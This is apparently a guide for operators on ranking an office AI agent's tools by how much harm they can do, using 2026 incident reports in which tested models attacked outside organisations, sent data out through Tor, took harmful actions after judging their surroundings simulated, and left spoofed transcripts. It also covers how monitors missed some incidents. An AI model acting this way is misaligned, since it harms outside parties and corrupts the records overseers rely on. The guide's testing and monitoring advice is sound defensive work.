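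An agent doing ordinary work may never make the worst call its tools allow, so the operator should make those calls with a script. For example, if the score sheet lists a limit of 100 email recipients, the script could try to email 101.

### Blocking the obvious route

The operator can find out which tools can replace each other by removing one and setting a task that would normally use it. For example, the assistant might have to tell a supplier about a late delivery without its email tool. If the message still arrives through a contact form, the form tool needs another entry in the ranking.

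Some test tasks should have no permitted solution. Anthropic acknowledges that, before its incidents, it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within the set limits and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. It has since built one, in which Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

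The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such results as important evidence, because models often give invalid reasons for believing that nobody real is involved. The agent's beliefs matter even less for a ranking, because a form that delivered the message in an accurate copy can also deliver it in the real system. A test with no harmful actions is weaker evidence, since an agent that suspects a test may behave better than usual.

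### Signs that the ranking is wrong

| What the operator finds | Likely mistake | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| A tool marked read-only changes something or sends data out | Somebody trusted the label | Rewrite the tool's entries and score it again |
| The agent reaches a blocked goal with another tool | The list of effects each tool can reproduce is incomplete | Add the route, and apply the same limit to both tools |
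| One call reaches more people than the sheet allows | A mailing list counted as one recipient | Raise the parties per call |
| The operator cannot withdraw a test message or payment in time | The sheet gives the service's official deadline | Shorten the recall window |
| Something happens after the session ends | The list leaves out scheduled actions | Add them, and cancel them whenever the agent stops |
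| A later session uses an account that an earlier one opened | The scores cover one session at a time | Add up reach across sessions |

### Searching the logs

The same signs can appear in the logs of a working agent. An agent's transcript, the record of its reasoning and tool calls, is not enough by itself. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. The operator should therefore compare transcripts with records the agent cannot edit, such as those of the mail service, the network proxy and the bank. An email in the mail service's log with no matching call in the transcript needs immediate attention.

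A search can also miss relevant transcripts. In its first search, of about 141,000 runs, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, but the search left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across those runs in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, though there may have been milder ones. The second stage also relied on a model's judgement, and a model can miss harm when a transcript contains arguments that everything is simulated.

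An office can use the same method on a smaller scale. Software picks out every recipient, site and payee that the list of effects does not cover, and a person reads those entries. Before starting, the operator should write down every place the agent's logs are kept, because a missing folder caused Anthropic more trouble than a misread transcript did.

### How long agents went unnoticed

The assumed stopping time can change the order of the tools, so it should come from evidence. The recent incidents are not encouraging.

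| Case | First effect | Discovery | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's incident | 25 July 2026 at the earliest | 28 July, by general security monitoring | Up to three days |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April 2026 at the earliest | 24 July, by a search of old transcripts | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | August, while gathering transcripts | Six to eight months |

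AISI's alarm went off because data was leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The monitoring that caught this wasn't designed to watch the test. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

Anthropic began searching only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything, so an operator cannot count on victims to complain. Until then, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished (Anthropic's August account).

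The agents did not keep acting for all those months. According to Anthropic, each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. The time to use for direct reach is therefore whichever comes first:

- the end of the session
- the detection delay plus the time needed to stop the agent

Ending the session leaves the effect in place, so the operator still needs a recall window longer than the whole detection delay to undo it.

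### What stopping time to assume

An always-on office assistant has no end of session to limit its reach. Its operator should assume that a problem will last only one hour after showing that somebody can detect it and stop the agent that fast. Otherwise, AISI's case suggests assuming at least 73 hours, with three days to notice the problem and one hour to act. AISI had a security team and working alarms, so an office with neither should assume months.

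Measuring reach over months would change the order in the worked example. Over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, the form tool would reach 1,200 × 2,160 ÷ 0.8 = 3.24 million people. That earns seven points for reach, so with the reach-first weights the form tool scores 3.5 + 0 + 0.6 = 4.1 and ranks above email, which stays at 4.0. Public posts are unlikely to keep reaching 100 new readers each for that long, but the form tool would overtake email after only about four weeks at that rate.

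Taking an hour to stop the agent is too slow for the email tool, which can reach all 10,000 addresses in 50 minutes. A faster alarm would barely help, so the operator has to limit email before the agent sends it.

The operator can measure both delays with a drill. At an unannounced time, perhaps a Friday evening, the agent's account sends a harmless but clearly forbidden message to an outside mailbox that the operator owns. The operator records when somebody notices and when that person has stopped the agent. After several drills, the operator uses the slowest result in the ranking.

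Monitors that block a call before it runs can cut the delay to zero for the calls they catch. Anthropic now uses them in its evaluations, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring among the changes AISI made before resuming most of its tests. But Anthropic found that the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked only two of the company's three main incidents. The ranking should therefore keep the longer stopping time to cover calls that monitors miss.

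### What agents do in ordinary use

The incidents come from security tests, which are not typical of how agents are used. The best evidence on ordinary use is the February 2026 study in which Anthropic rated 998,481 tool calls.

Anthropic used two sources. The rated calls were a random sample from its public API, which lets customers' software use its models. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not group the calls into sessions. Claude Code provided complete sessions, though mostly of software work. Claude did the classifying, and privacy limits kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data themselves.

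Eighty percent of the API calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a need for approval. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

The figure for human involvement is an upper bound. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, its findings of no human involvement were nearly always correct, but it sometimes classified transcripts as involving a person when none was involved. For instance, a transcript may contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating it. Some customers may have people review results later, which Anthropic cannot see.

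### Why a low average is little comfort

In a sample this large, 0.8% is about 8,000 calls. At that rate, an office assistant making 120 calls an hour would make roughly one irreversible call an hour, and that call could be an email to 100 people.

The percentage also falls whenever an agent does more harmless work. An agent that reads 999 files and then deletes the customer database has an irreversible share of 0.1%, well below the 0.8% average. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and long programming jobs with many file edits weigh heavily in a sample of individual calls. An assistant that mostly handles email would probably have a much higher share. The 0.8% is useful for estimating how many approvals a rule would require, but it should not lower any tool's score.

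### Why approval may not happen

People supervise agents less closely as they get used to them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so some of the increase may come from users adjusting their settings. Auto mode has since become the default on several plans, so manual approval is probably rarer now.

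Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does before it stops or the user interrupts. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and argues that requiring approval for every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer.

Relying on interruption makes sense for code, which a programmer can test and restore. It works badly for a tool with no recall window, since an interruption cannot bring back an email. It also depends on somebody watching. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. In 45 minutes, the office assistant could make 9,000 email deliveries.

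On the API, people appeared to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but 67% for highly complex ones. Neither figure measures how often a person approved an irreversible call. Operators should therefore score high-ranked tools as if their calls will run without human approval, unless software enforces the approval and the user cannot switch it off. Enforced approval still needs testing, and the operator can do this by mixing a few bad requests with ordinary ones during a replay and counting how many the approver refuses.

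### METR's review

Most of what is known about these incidents comes from the organisations involved. In September, Anthropic said it had signed an agreement for METR to independently investigate its four cases. METR was to have wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. AISI also planned a METR review and was still settling its scope in August.

METR had published neither review by early December 2026. Three of its other publications are easy to mistake for them. The August investigation covers only the OpenAI incident. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the Risk Report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up research.

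When the reviews appear, operators should check what METR had to leave out. In the assessment of research speed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions about risk. For now, the organisations have reported the detection delays themselves. They seem unlikely to have exaggerated such embarrassing delays, but the true delays could be longer if either search missed something.

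### When to rank again

Four kinds of change call for a new ranking, even if the agent seems to be working well.

| Change | Why the old ranking may fail | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | It can extend the reach of the others, as the customer lookup tool did for email | Which tools can use what it returns |
| A new credential | One key can turn a code tool into a way to delete live data | Everything the key permits, tested on a copy |
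| A new model | It may find routes that the old one missed | The replay tasks, especially those with a blocked route |
| A new recipient group | One address may now reach the whole company | Parties per call and onward spread |

A new model is the easiest of these to overlook because every setting stays the same. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

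The operator should also redo the ranking after an incident, a failed drill or any of the signs of error in the table above. Testing a new model once, before it goes live, may not be enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic added a 24-hour review before using Mythos Preview widely as an agent inside the company, yet the most worrying behaviour emerged only in later, monitored use. The institute recommends staged deployment and recurrent authorisation, meaning that permission to run an agent has to be renewed.

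An office can put an expiry date on the ranking, perhaps three months ahead, and narrow the agent's permissions if nobody has repeated the tests by then. Repeating them should take much less work than the first round, because the copy, the tasks and the earlier results already exist.
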